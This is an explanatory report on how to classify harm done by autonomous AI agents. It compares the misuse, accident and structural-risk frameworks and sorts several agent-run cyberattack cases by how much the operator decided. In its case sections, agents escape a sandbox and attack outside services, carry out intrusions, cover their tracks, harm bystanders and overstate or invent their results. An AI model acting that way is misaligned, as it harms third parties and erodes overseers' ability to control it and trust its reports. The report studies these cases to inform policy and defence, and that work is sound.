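# Misuse, accident or structural risk: classifying the harm done by autonomous AI agents

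## The three categories and what an autonomous agent is

Researchers and policymakers usually classify the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do by its cause. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for instance by cloning a relative's voice to trick a victim into sending money. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways that nobody responsible for it intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Structural risk arises from incentives, competition or the environment in which people build and use AI, and would remain even if any one of those people behaved differently.

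Classifying a harm matters because each category suggests a different remedy and a different party to apply it. The categories date from years when AI mostly meant face recognition, translation and recommendation engines. Harm done by AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions, is harder to classify. When a criminal gives an agent a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, the harm results from the criminal's intent, from choices the agent made without the criminal, and usually from some weakness in the surroundings that let the attempt succeed.

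### Misuse, accidents and structure

By 2019, most introductions to AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accepted both categories but argued that they left out a great deal.

The article defines misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious. Its examples are realistic fake video for political disruption, automated phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and small drones that carry a bomb and find their own way to a target. Since the same technology also has good uses, people who worried about misuse looked for ways to keep it from those who would abuse it, such as reviewing AI research before publication. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, with the self-driving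 car as the standard example. Engineers tried to reduce the risk of accidents by making systems interpretable, so that people can see why a system does what it does, and robust, so that an error or a new situation does not end in catastrophe.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the misuse and accident perspectives tend to consider only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Governments and companies then focus their policies on that step by writing ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology, and punishing culpable individuals to deter others. The chain is often much longer, so there are more opportunities to break it.

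Their historical example is the European railways before 1914. Because train schedules interlocked, a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though governments acted largely out of defensive motives and uncertainty. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a kind of cause without proving that it was at work.

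The modern example is an early 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an accident in the technical sense. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that more or better engineers might have helped, but market and career pressures would still have pushed towards trading safety for a smoother ride.

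Railways changed the situation in which governments had to make decisions. At Uber the influence ran the other way, and the situation shaped what people did with a technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to study both directions, and they gave examples from security policy. If AI lets one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state may feel compelled to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. If AI helps hackers more than it helps defenders, states come under more pressure to break into each other's networks pre-emptively. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also quoted the American defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Work knew that such weapons carry a high risk of accidents, but competition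 could make that risk seem worth taking.

In their article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the three perspectives by what policymakers would try to change under each. This is a counterfactual test of whether the harm would still have happened if one party or condition had been different. Someone who treats a harm as misuse will want to change the malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology. Someone who treats it as an accident will want to change the engineer, who could have been more patient, competent or careful. They argued that in many situations changing either person would leave the level of risk about the same, and that the situation is then what needs to change. They compared it to an avalanche, where learning why the slope had become so steep can be more useful than finding out what set it off. Changing a situation normally takes collective action. Within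 a country, this is done by legislatures, agencies and courts that regulate and assign liability. Between countries, it depends on norms and institutions, which no overarching authority can impose.

(The article also uses the word "agent", in the social scientist's sense of anyone who acts. The hacker and the engineer are agents in that sense, and an AI agent is something else.)

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to complement misuse and accident, rather than as a third category that excludes them. They expected to find structural causes behind events that at first look like plain accidents or misuse, and gave the Uber crash as an example. On this view, a burglary by AI can be misuse and also have structural causes, so an analyst who has established the burglar's guilt still has reason to ask what conditions made the burglary possible.

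### Two later schemes

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, turned the three perspectives into four areas of risk in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper sets out how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means roughly AI that matches the best one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks by the measures that would reduce them, so it separates them by features such as who, if anyone, has bad intent.

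In this scheme, misuse happens when a user, who is the adversary, intentionally instructs an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker might get an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure.

In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". For example, it might give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human checking. "Knowingly" here covers any reason for the harmful output that the system could in principle have predicted, because the reason lies in the system itself or in its training. The system need not be hiding anything or be able to put the reason into words, so a learned bias against some group of loan applicants counts.

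Mistakes are harms that an AI system causes without knowing that its outputs would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes a blackout because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Similarly, a system might joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. In both cases, the harm occurs because nobody gave the system the relevant facts. Shah and colleagues add two conditions to distinguish mistakes from the other categories. The user must not have asked for or intended the harmful consequences, since that would be misuse. The sequence of outputs must also be short, so that circumstances stay roughly constant while the system acts. Harm that builds up over longer periods belongs with structural risks.

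Structural risks are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. A harm is structural only if it would still have happened even if one person had acted differently, or one AI system had been better aligned or under tighter safety controls. No human or AI system intends these harms, and they develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to act.

This last definition is narrower than the 2019 perspective, even though Shah and colleagues cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for it. A single engineer who insisted on leaving the emergency brake on would probably have prevented the death in the Uber crash. Under the 2025 wording, the crash would therefore not obviously count as a structural harm, although it was the main illustration of why analysts need to think about structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structure as a way of looking at any harm, whereas the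 DeepMind paper makes it a class that a given harm may or may not belong to, though the paper's areas can overlap.

The choice of area also determines who has to act. Shah and colleagues want the developer to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. For misalignment, they want better training and, in case that fails, the precautions a company takes against an untrusted insider, such as limited access and constant monitoring. For mistakes, they rely on ordinary safety engineering: testing, checks on actions before they take effect, and staged release. They leave structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply alone. A company that calls a harm structural is therefore implying that others must provide most of the remedy.

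A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) returned to three categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided their review of the evidence. The first category is malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm. It covers fraud and other crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The second is malfunctions, in which AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. These include everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The third is systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The report's examples are disrupted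 labour markets and a weakening of people's ability to make their own choices.

The three schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Source of the harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who means to cause it | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use (includes cyberattacks) |
| An AI system that behaves in unintended ways | Accidents | Misalignment, if the system knows; mistakes, if it does not | Malfunctions (include loss of control) |
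| Incentives, competition, wide deployment | Structural perspective | Structural risks | Systemic risks |

Categories in the same row are not always equivalent. Bengio and colleagues' systemic risks cover AI's effects on society, which are only half of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. The other half is the pressure that competition puts on people who build and deploy AI. The 2026 review also discusses this pressure, but as a reason companies might cut back on safeguards and so make loss of control more likely. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

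The definitions in the misuse row also differ. Shah and colleagues (2025) require misuse to go against the developer's intent, while Bengio and colleagues (2026) require only that someone intentionally uses the system to cause harm. If a criminal group trained its own model for extortion and then used it, the case would count as malicious use under the 2026 definition but not as misuse under the 2025 one.

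Definitions of "misalignment" vary more. Bengio and colleagues use the word for a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Google DeepMind counts only the developer's intent. The choice of definition determines whether an agent used by a criminal is misaligned. An agent that does everything the criminal wants is aligned with its user, but it may be breaking the developer's rules. Unless a source defines it differently, this report follows DeepMind and uses "misalignment" to mean that the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

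The 2026 review also discusses agents in more than one part. It places cyberattacks under malicious use. Under malfunctions, it warns that agents are riskier than other systems because their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage. It also lists there the possibility that somebody instructs an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI, so a malfunction can originate in a person's deliberate instruction. Bengio and colleagues accept such overlaps, since they do not claim that their categories are mutually exclusive.

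The contents of the categories have also changed. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems were not capable of causing loss of control. In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in a real system. The panel also defined loss of control more loosely, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

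### Agents, operators and developers

Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) defines AI agents as software that can perform tasks independently and on behalf of a user. More exactly, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for controlling a computer by typing instructions). A chatbot, by contrast, responds to one question or instruction at a time.

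An agent is built around a model, a trained program that takes in text and produces more text. A model alone can only answer, so programmers surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that connects it to tools and keeps a record of what it has done. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the user often states the goal in ordinary language, and the agent then plans, reasons and uses its tools in repeated rounds. In a typical round, the model reads the goal and the record of earlier steps and chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The rounds continue until the agent reaches the goal or abandons it, or until somebody stops the agent. Some agents also hand parts of the work to other agents.

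Each action an agent takes depends on what its earlier ones turned up, so nobody writes the list of actions in advance. The same goal may lead to quite different actions on different days. How much an agent can do, and how much damage it can cause, depends heavily on its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues single out the systems it deals with, the channels it can use to reach the outside world, and its permissions, for example to spend money or open accounts.

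The operator is the person or group that gives the agent its goal and starts it. Shah and colleagues' "user" is usually the same party. The developer is the organisation that trained the model the agent runs on. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which would include a firm that writes only the scaffolding. The narrower sense is useful because the operator, the scaffolding firm and the developer can be separate parties who have never been in contact. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and an operator can run such a model on private machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off.

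A self-directed step is an action that the agent chose and the operator neither specified nor approved. A command that the agent proposes and runs only after the operator clicks "yes" is not self-directed. The same command is self-directed if the agent runs it without waiting for approval, even if the operator finds it in a log the next day. Many agents allow both arrangements, and an operator can switch between them in the middle of a task. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, and one can roughly measure it by counting the self-directed steps and considering how much depended on them.

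In an invented case, a man installs an agent on a rented server and tells it, in one sentence, to get into a company's payroll system and send that month's wages to his account. While he sleeps, the agent takes several hundred actions. It learns from the company's public pages that an outside firm maintains the payroll software, and gets into that firm's network with a password that an employee had used on another site. To cover its tracks, it shuts down the machine that stores the firm's activity logs. That machine also runs a clinic's appointment system, and the clinic has to turn patients away for two days. By morning the money is in the man's account, and he later learns about the clinic from the news.

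The theft is misuse in all three schemes. The harm to the clinic is harder to classify, because the man did not know the clinic existed and the agent shut down the machine on its own initiative. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the shutdown looks like misalignment if the clinic's name was in files the agent had already read, assuming the developer had forbidden such conduct. It looks like a mistake if nothing within the agent's reach mentioned a clinic. The old password and the shared machine were there before the man typed anything. If firms of that kind routinely save money this way, someone else with an agent could exploit the same weaknesses even after his arrest.

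One response is to create a hybrid category for cases that combine a malicious human goal with harmful choices by the AI system. Another is to keep the familiar categories and decide by foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in a party's position would have expected that kind of harm. The man would be responsible for the harm to the clinic if anyone who releases an agent on a company's network should expect damage to bystanders. The same test applies to the developer, who knew nothing of the man or the company but may have known well what the model could do.

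## Recorded cases, sorted by how much the operator decided

The payroll thief in the invented case made one decision and left several hundred to his agent. Real operators have divided the decisions differently. In every attack, the operator or the agent must decide the goal, which systems to enter, and what to do after each step succeeds or fails. An operator can make all of these decisions, or set only the goal and leave the rest to the agent.

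Investigators have documented three malicious campaigns well enough to establish roughly who decided what. Two other incidents, which had no malicious operator, are useful for comparison because if agents do similar harm when nobody wants it, the operator's malice cannot fully explain the harm.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to break into other organisations. Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the intrusions to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and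 government agencies among them. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

People set the goal and picked the targets, and Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. Tactical work here means examining networks, breaking into them and sorting what was found there. Short accounts often drop the word "tactical". The law firm Paul, Weiss, for instance, applied the same percentage to the whole operation in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. But the whole operation also included choosing the victims and deciding what to steal, and people did both.

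Anthropic estimated in its public announcement that humans intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. According to the full report, the operators decided whether to go from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to move deeper into a network, and which data to take and keep. The operators therefore approved each escalation, and these were the gravest steps in the campaign. The AI mostly directed the thousands of smaller steps between them.

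The 80 to 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to who was in control. It measures the amount of work, and an operator who makes only a few decisions can still control the whole operation. Anthropic also had to estimate the figure from the pace and volume of requests that reached its own systems, and could not see what the operators did elsewhere.

The operators had a practical reason to stay involved, because somebody had to check Claude's results. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regarded this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

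The harm was that a small number of organisations, which Anthropic did not name, lost confidential information. Anthropic itself discovered the campaign, because it could monitor the service on which the group ran the agent. The Hacker News reported that the company banned the accounts and added defences meant to flag similar attacks.

### One hacker and more than 1,200 sites

A year later, an operator decided much less. Beginning around 2 October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen control panels that hackers had left open to anyone on the internet. The panels belonged to copies of Cairn, a free program that coordinates several agents working on one problem. Fagerland could watch attacks through them as they happened. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story published in Claims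 Journal, describes the most prolific of these hackers, a Chinese speaker whose agents broke into websites of more than 100 companies. The victims included the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) is NorForge's own account of how Cairn divides decisions between the operator and the agents. Fagerland signed it with only his first name. The operator enters a starting point and a goal, and the agents then work in cycles. They post each discovery, which Cairn calls a "fact", on a board they can all read, and they form an "intent", which is what they have decided to do next. The operator can add hints to the board at any time, but the attack continues with or without them.

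This arrangement is not specific to crime. Snorre calls Cairn a general problem-solving engine, and many of the open panels he found seemed to belong to legitimate testers, whom companies hire to look for weaknesses in their systems. Cairn's author wrote on X that the program was not designed for hacking attacks and that they did not intend any such use. The author, the hacker and the model developers were all separate parties.

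The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. They outlined some preferred tactics, so the operator had a small part in choosing the steps as well as setting the goal.

It is harder to say who chose the targets. According to a typical task, the sites on its list were real online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, their traffic was within a certain range, and an automatic check had confirmed that they took orders. Snorre concluded that the operator had largely automated sending tasks to the agents. On that reading, a person decided what kind of business to attack, and software supplied the names, some of which the operator may never have read.

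The agents also made choices within a target. In one attack they found no weakness in a big company's main public application, so they looked for other systems connected with the company, chose one and worked on it for hours until they reported success. At Cummins, the site was part of the company's web presence, but an outside vendor operated it. We don't know whether the hacker or an agent picked that site, but the vendor is in much the same position as the clinic in the payroll example.

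The campaign began on 25 September, and by mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into roughly one in twelve. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so a hundred of them would have taken 2,300 hours one at a time, but the campaign had lasted only about 500. The agents must therefore have attacked several sites at once, and one person could not have followed every attack. Fagerland estimated that the models cost $5,000, or about $50 for each successful break-in, including the cost of the failures. The hacker seemed to be using both Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

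It is less certain that the hacker was one person. Claims Journal refers to a single hacker throughout. NorForge describes a cluster of activity, with over 1,100 attack projects on 14 panels, which it calls both an actor and a group. It linked panels by their contents, such as language, targets and instructions. Those links are good evidence of a common source but cannot establish how many people were involved. If there were several, the campaign is weaker evidence of what one person can now do alone, although the brevity of the instructions and the cost remain striking.

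Most of the known harm is the intrusion itself. Reuters could not determine how much data the agents took. Deere saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, SharkNinja said the site held only product-support material, and Cummins was still investigating. Two smaller businesses acknowledged that the hacker had compromised them, and the other victims did not reply. Snorre believed the hacker aimed to keep access to shops' payment systems and make money from it later. If so, much of the damage had yet to happen when he published. Among the other hackers on the open panels, one stole a large collection of credit-card data, and another used agents to try to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

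This case is in some ways better documented than the espionage campaign. A reporter independently reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity, identified the victims and presented the findings to them. But the count of more than 100 break-ins draws on the agents' logs of their own work, and Claude invented credentials in 2025, which is a reason for some caution about such logs.

### The operation that Google called the first without a human

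Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November 2026, describes a system that Google's security researchers named exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that the researchers believed it had carried out the first cyberattack run entirely by AI, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion.

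The system links several agents and models, some running on commercial services and others on the operator's own machines. It looks for weaknesses in widely used web software, writes code to exploit them and runs that code against real sites. *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026) reports that it attacked without asking for anyone's approval and needed no further instructions. GTG-1002's operators had kept the decision to attack for themselves.

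Fagerland had already said in October that commercially available agents could complete a whole intrusion without human help, and Anthropic had announced its own first in 2025. The claims are compatible because each company meant something different by "first". Anthropic meant a large attack with little human involvement. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that exploit_agent was the first example her team had identified of an attacker using language models to find a weakness, write the attack code and use it to get in. Earlier cases may have gone unobserved.

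"No human at any stage" also applies only to the intrusion. Somebody installed the system, gave it access to the models and left it running. That person also seems to have preferred certain victims, because the stolen data on the server came from French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google has not established how exact the preference was. The operator may have chosen every victim by entering a list of sites, or may have named only a country and a few kinds of business and let the software choose most or all of them.

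It is also unclear whether one party was behind the whole system. Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because the code contained Russian comments, but it did not name a group or a state. One comment was an instruction to enter access keys for "auto-exploitation" in a configuration file rather than in a chat. Such notes are more common when one person writes a program and another uses it, though people also leave them for themselves. Information Age reported only that a Russian speaker might have developed the framework, operated it, or both. The server also held ready-made scripts for use after a break-in, including one that removed the tools of rival intruders. Whoever prepared those scripts decided part of the sequence in advance, so an agent did not choose every step afresh.

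Investigators learned of exploit_agent because its server was exposed to the internet. They found victims' data there along with the software, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Some of the attack code that AI systems wrote did not work, and the tools often left traces that a security team could recognise. The operation is the strongest example of an operator giving up control over the steps, but the evidence of how much harm it caused is among the weakest.

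The operators' carelessness exposed both this operation and the Cairn campaign. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels and supposed that such actors know how to secure them. The recorded cases therefore probably over-represent operators who pay little attention to their own tools, and who may also be the most likely to leave an agent unsupervised. More careful operators may intervene more often, or they may delegate just as much without getting caught.

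### From February to November 2026

In February 2026, the international review by Bengio and colleagues found that autonomous attacks were still limited. In a report of 12 February on the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) similarly described attackers who used AI to work faster, mainly in studying targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software, while a person still directed the work. The espionage campaign of September 2025 was more autonomous than this, but people still approved each escalation.

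By 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) was describing a transition from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use, and it had seen an attacker use AI to help find a weakness and write the code to exploit it. In August, attackers targeting hundreds of organisations broke into the systems of customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print-management software. According to Information Age, they used language models to compile target lists as well as to carry out attacks, so AI helped choose the victims.

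Claims Journal mentions two more campaigns, both documented by the Israeli security firm Gambit Security. In August the firm found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a commercial AI tool for programmers, to break into seven organisations. In September it described break-ins by agents at 25 companies, in which at least 600,000 credit-card records were stolen. That documented loss is far larger than in either the Cairn campaign or the exploit_agent operation, although those two attracted more attention for their autonomy. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another case, from Google's research, in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud computing resource and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours.

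Google's November report described a system that searched for weaknesses and exploited them unattended. Nine months earlier, its researchers had described AI as helping human attackers. They also saw Cairn used in activity against an American aerospace organisation, and a group linked to China building an automated framework, probably for espionage.

Some of this may reflect a change in what investigators looked for. NorForge began searching for open panels only after Gambit's September report mentioned Cairn, and it then found more than 20 malicious ones within days. They were probably not the first. Google counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the software's maker knew of them, against 11 a month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight a month in 2025. But the count covers all attackers, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure how much agents contributed to the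 rise.

Reported speeds also vary. Vanderlee spoke of agents that reach their objectives in "seconds and minutes", whereas successful break-ins in the Cairn campaign typically took most of a day. Much of what AI produces for attackers is useless. After a software maker repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of pieces of purported attack code appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

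The weaknesses that attackers exploit have changed less. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers were still mostly going after known problems that nobody had fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, thought that states kept an advantage in long and sophisticated operations, while smaller criminal groups could now do work they previously had to hire a specialist for. The reports from 2026 describe operators handing more decisions to AI agents, and a wider range of people able to do so, more than they describe a new kind of break-in.

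### Two cases without a malicious operator

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. An agent had escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to keep the test away from the outside world. The models took more than 17,000 automated actions. On 30 July, the Norwegian technology newspaper digi.no reported that the agent had gone on to attack four other services, which was not publicly known at first (Mehammer, 2026, *OpenAI-agent angrep flere enn først kjent*).

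OpenAI was both the developer and the operator here, and it had set a goal that involved hacking, so the case is a less clear contrast than it first appears. OpenAI wanted a demonstration of hacking, but it did not want the agent to hack anyone outside the test, and it did not choose the real victims. Otto notes that the agent did not seem to be aimed at specific targets. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer.

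A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each of 17,000 actions would need about 47 hours without a break, so approving every step is hardly practical for OpenAI or for a criminal. GTG-1002 approved only the escalations, which takes much less time but works only if the agent stops and asks when it reaches one.

In both the evaluation and the exploit_agent operation, an agent entered the systems of organisations that had not agreed to it, and no person approved the individual steps. The operators wanted different things, so anyone who classifies harm by the operator's intent has to put the two cases in separate categories. A defender at one of the attacked companies would have faced much the same problem in either case.

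In the last case, which is trivial by comparison, an Australian user's AI assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist. Nobody had a criminal purpose, and the stranger lost only a place in a queue. But the loss fell on somebody who had no dealings with the user or the assistant, as it did on the clinic, and it happened during an ordinary errand. An assistant that treats other people's places as obstacles can harm them without any malicious instruction, and an agent might be able to alter many things more dangerous than a waitlist.

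The table sets out who made the decisions in the five cases.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the targets | Who chose the steps | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | The group | Claude for 80 to 90% of tactical work; people approved each escalation | Break-ins at a handful of about 30 targets |
| Cairn campaign, September and October 2026 | A Chinese-speaking hacker, possibly several | The hacker chose the kind of business; software probably supplied the names | The agents, after brief instructions on tactics | Break-ins at more than 100 companies' sites; extent of data theft unknown |
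| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | An unidentified operator, probably Russian-speaking | The operator favoured French sites; who picked each one is unknown | The agents, with some ready-made scripts | Stolen data on the server; number of victims undisclosed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, as a test of hacking ability | The agent | The agent, in more than 17,000 actions | Hugging Face breached; four other services attacked |
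| Gym waitlist | A private user with no wish to harm anyone | The assistant | The assistant | A stranger lost a place in the queue |

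## The case for calling it misuse

In each of the three malicious campaigns, a person directed an AI system to take something that belonged to somebody else. For those who classify such cases as misuse, this is sufficient. The operators varied widely in how many steps they chose themselves, but all of them meant to do harm, and the steps served that purpose whether the operator or the AI chose them.

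The payroll thief shows why calling the harm misuse is attractive. Imagine a second thief who uses the same agent against the same company but stays awake and approves every command. Both men want the wages and both get them. If only the supervised theft counts as misuse, a thief can avoid that classification by leaving the agent unsupervised.

The counterfactual test seems to support the same conclusion. The agent would have done nothing without the man's instruction, and he could probably have used another model if that one had been unavailable. The Cairn hacker seems to have used models from two companies. The test is less clear about the clinic, which would have stayed open if the agent had covered its tracks some other way, even though the man's intention would have been the same.

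Supporters of the misuse view can reply that operators often choose not to know the details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who give an agent a general goal, such as finding a use for a stolen password, and let it examine the victim's systems, write and run programs, and keep trying until it succeeds. The operator may often not understand the systems under attack. Much of the agent's value to a criminal is that he doesn't have to, so it would be odd if his ignorance made the harm less of a misuse. It is harder to say whether a person can intend a step he never imagined, a question lawyers have long faced when one person acts through another.

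### Why DeepMind sorts by bad intent

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by asking which actor has bad intent, because bad people and bad AI systems call for different countermeasures. Societies already have ways to prevent deliberate harm by people. Police can intercept an attack, the threat of prison deters most people from attempting one, and a company can refuse to serve someone. These measures do little against a model that has itself acquired a harmful goal and needs different training or tighter limits.

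Developers also test defences against misuse and misalignment differently. For misuse, a team poses as a malicious customer and tries to get harmful help from the model. For misalignment, the team trains or instructs the model to attempt harm and checks whether the surrounding controls stop it.

In April 2025, before any of the three campaigns came to light, Shah and colleagues listed autonomous cyberattacks as a misuse risk. They expected this capability to let any motivated attacker operate on a much larger scale. They argued that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help. One person can already use a car as a weapon, and in future one person might be able to use a fleet. Automation multiplies the harm the person can do in this example, but the intent is still the person's. Their definition of misuse also covers anyone who deploys an AI system to cause harm, even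 if they only start the agent.

Because one scenario may fall into several of their risk areas, Shah and colleagues recommend starting with the countermeasures from each area involved. Their reasoning supports using misuse countermeasures against an agent with a criminal operator, but not relying on those countermeasures alone.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company designed its additional safety work both to prevent malicious users from abusing the model and to prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions independently.

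### The comparison with worms

People had to assign blame for unsupervised software long before anyone built an AI agent. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread by guessing passwords and exploiting known flaws, without further input from Morris.

Morris had tried to limit the number of copies. The worm checked whether a machine already had one, but an administrator could have faked the answer, so Morris made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies accumulated until machines became unusable. Within a day the worm had infected thousands of computers, by a common estimate about a tenth of those on the internet.

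NotPetya did much more damage in June 2017. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread by itself through company networks, making data unreadable. It hit the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and companies in Russia. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence. Outsiders cannot be sure how far NotPetya was meant to spread, but its makers presumably did not plan to harm Russian firms.

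Neither Morris nor the attackers behind NotPetya picked most of their victims individually. A jury still convicted Morris, and governments treated NotPetya as a state attack rather than a software failure. If unsupervised spread did not make those cases accidents, supporters of the misuse view see no reason why an agent's unsupervised steps should make the harm it does an accident.

A worm, however, carries out choices that its author has already made. Morris picked one in seven and wrote it into the program, and anyone who reads the code can work out what the worm will do on a given machine. The payroll thief wrote nothing about servers that store activity logs. His agent formed its plan for the server during the night, based on what it had found, and on another night it might have left the server alone.

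Some operations fall between these two. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage actor whose agents checked whether security products detected the actor's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. A person designed this cycle and so decided that the malware would evade detection, but the agents decided how to change it each time.

An agent's unpredictability does not obviously excuse its operator. Morris failed to predict the effect of his own worm, and an operator who wants a system that works out its own methods is asking for choices he cannot foresee. The history of worms is a good reason to keep blaming the operator, but it is a poor guide to the agent's part in the harm, because a worm makes no decisions. Developers train their models to refuse harmful work, so when such a model carries out an attack, a safeguard has failed that no worm ever had.

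### How companies label these operations

Developers classify agent-run attacks as misuse. Anthropic assigned the investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign to a team that investigates misuse, and said the operators had manipulated Claude. Its September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI either carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Anthropic organizes the report by type of harm, with headings such as cyber operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. The report has no separate heading for operations in which the AI made most of the choices.

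OpenAI (2025) uses a similar phrase, "malicious uses", for its own cases. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, though this count was not limited to agents.

Academic researchers use much the same classification. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 standard tests of agent safety. They classify harmful tasks that an agent carries out at a user's request as "direct misuse", however many steps the tasks take. They also classify harm done with tools by its root cause. If an agent breaks out of its permitted environment because a malicious user wanted it to, they count this as the user's misuse, not the agent's error.

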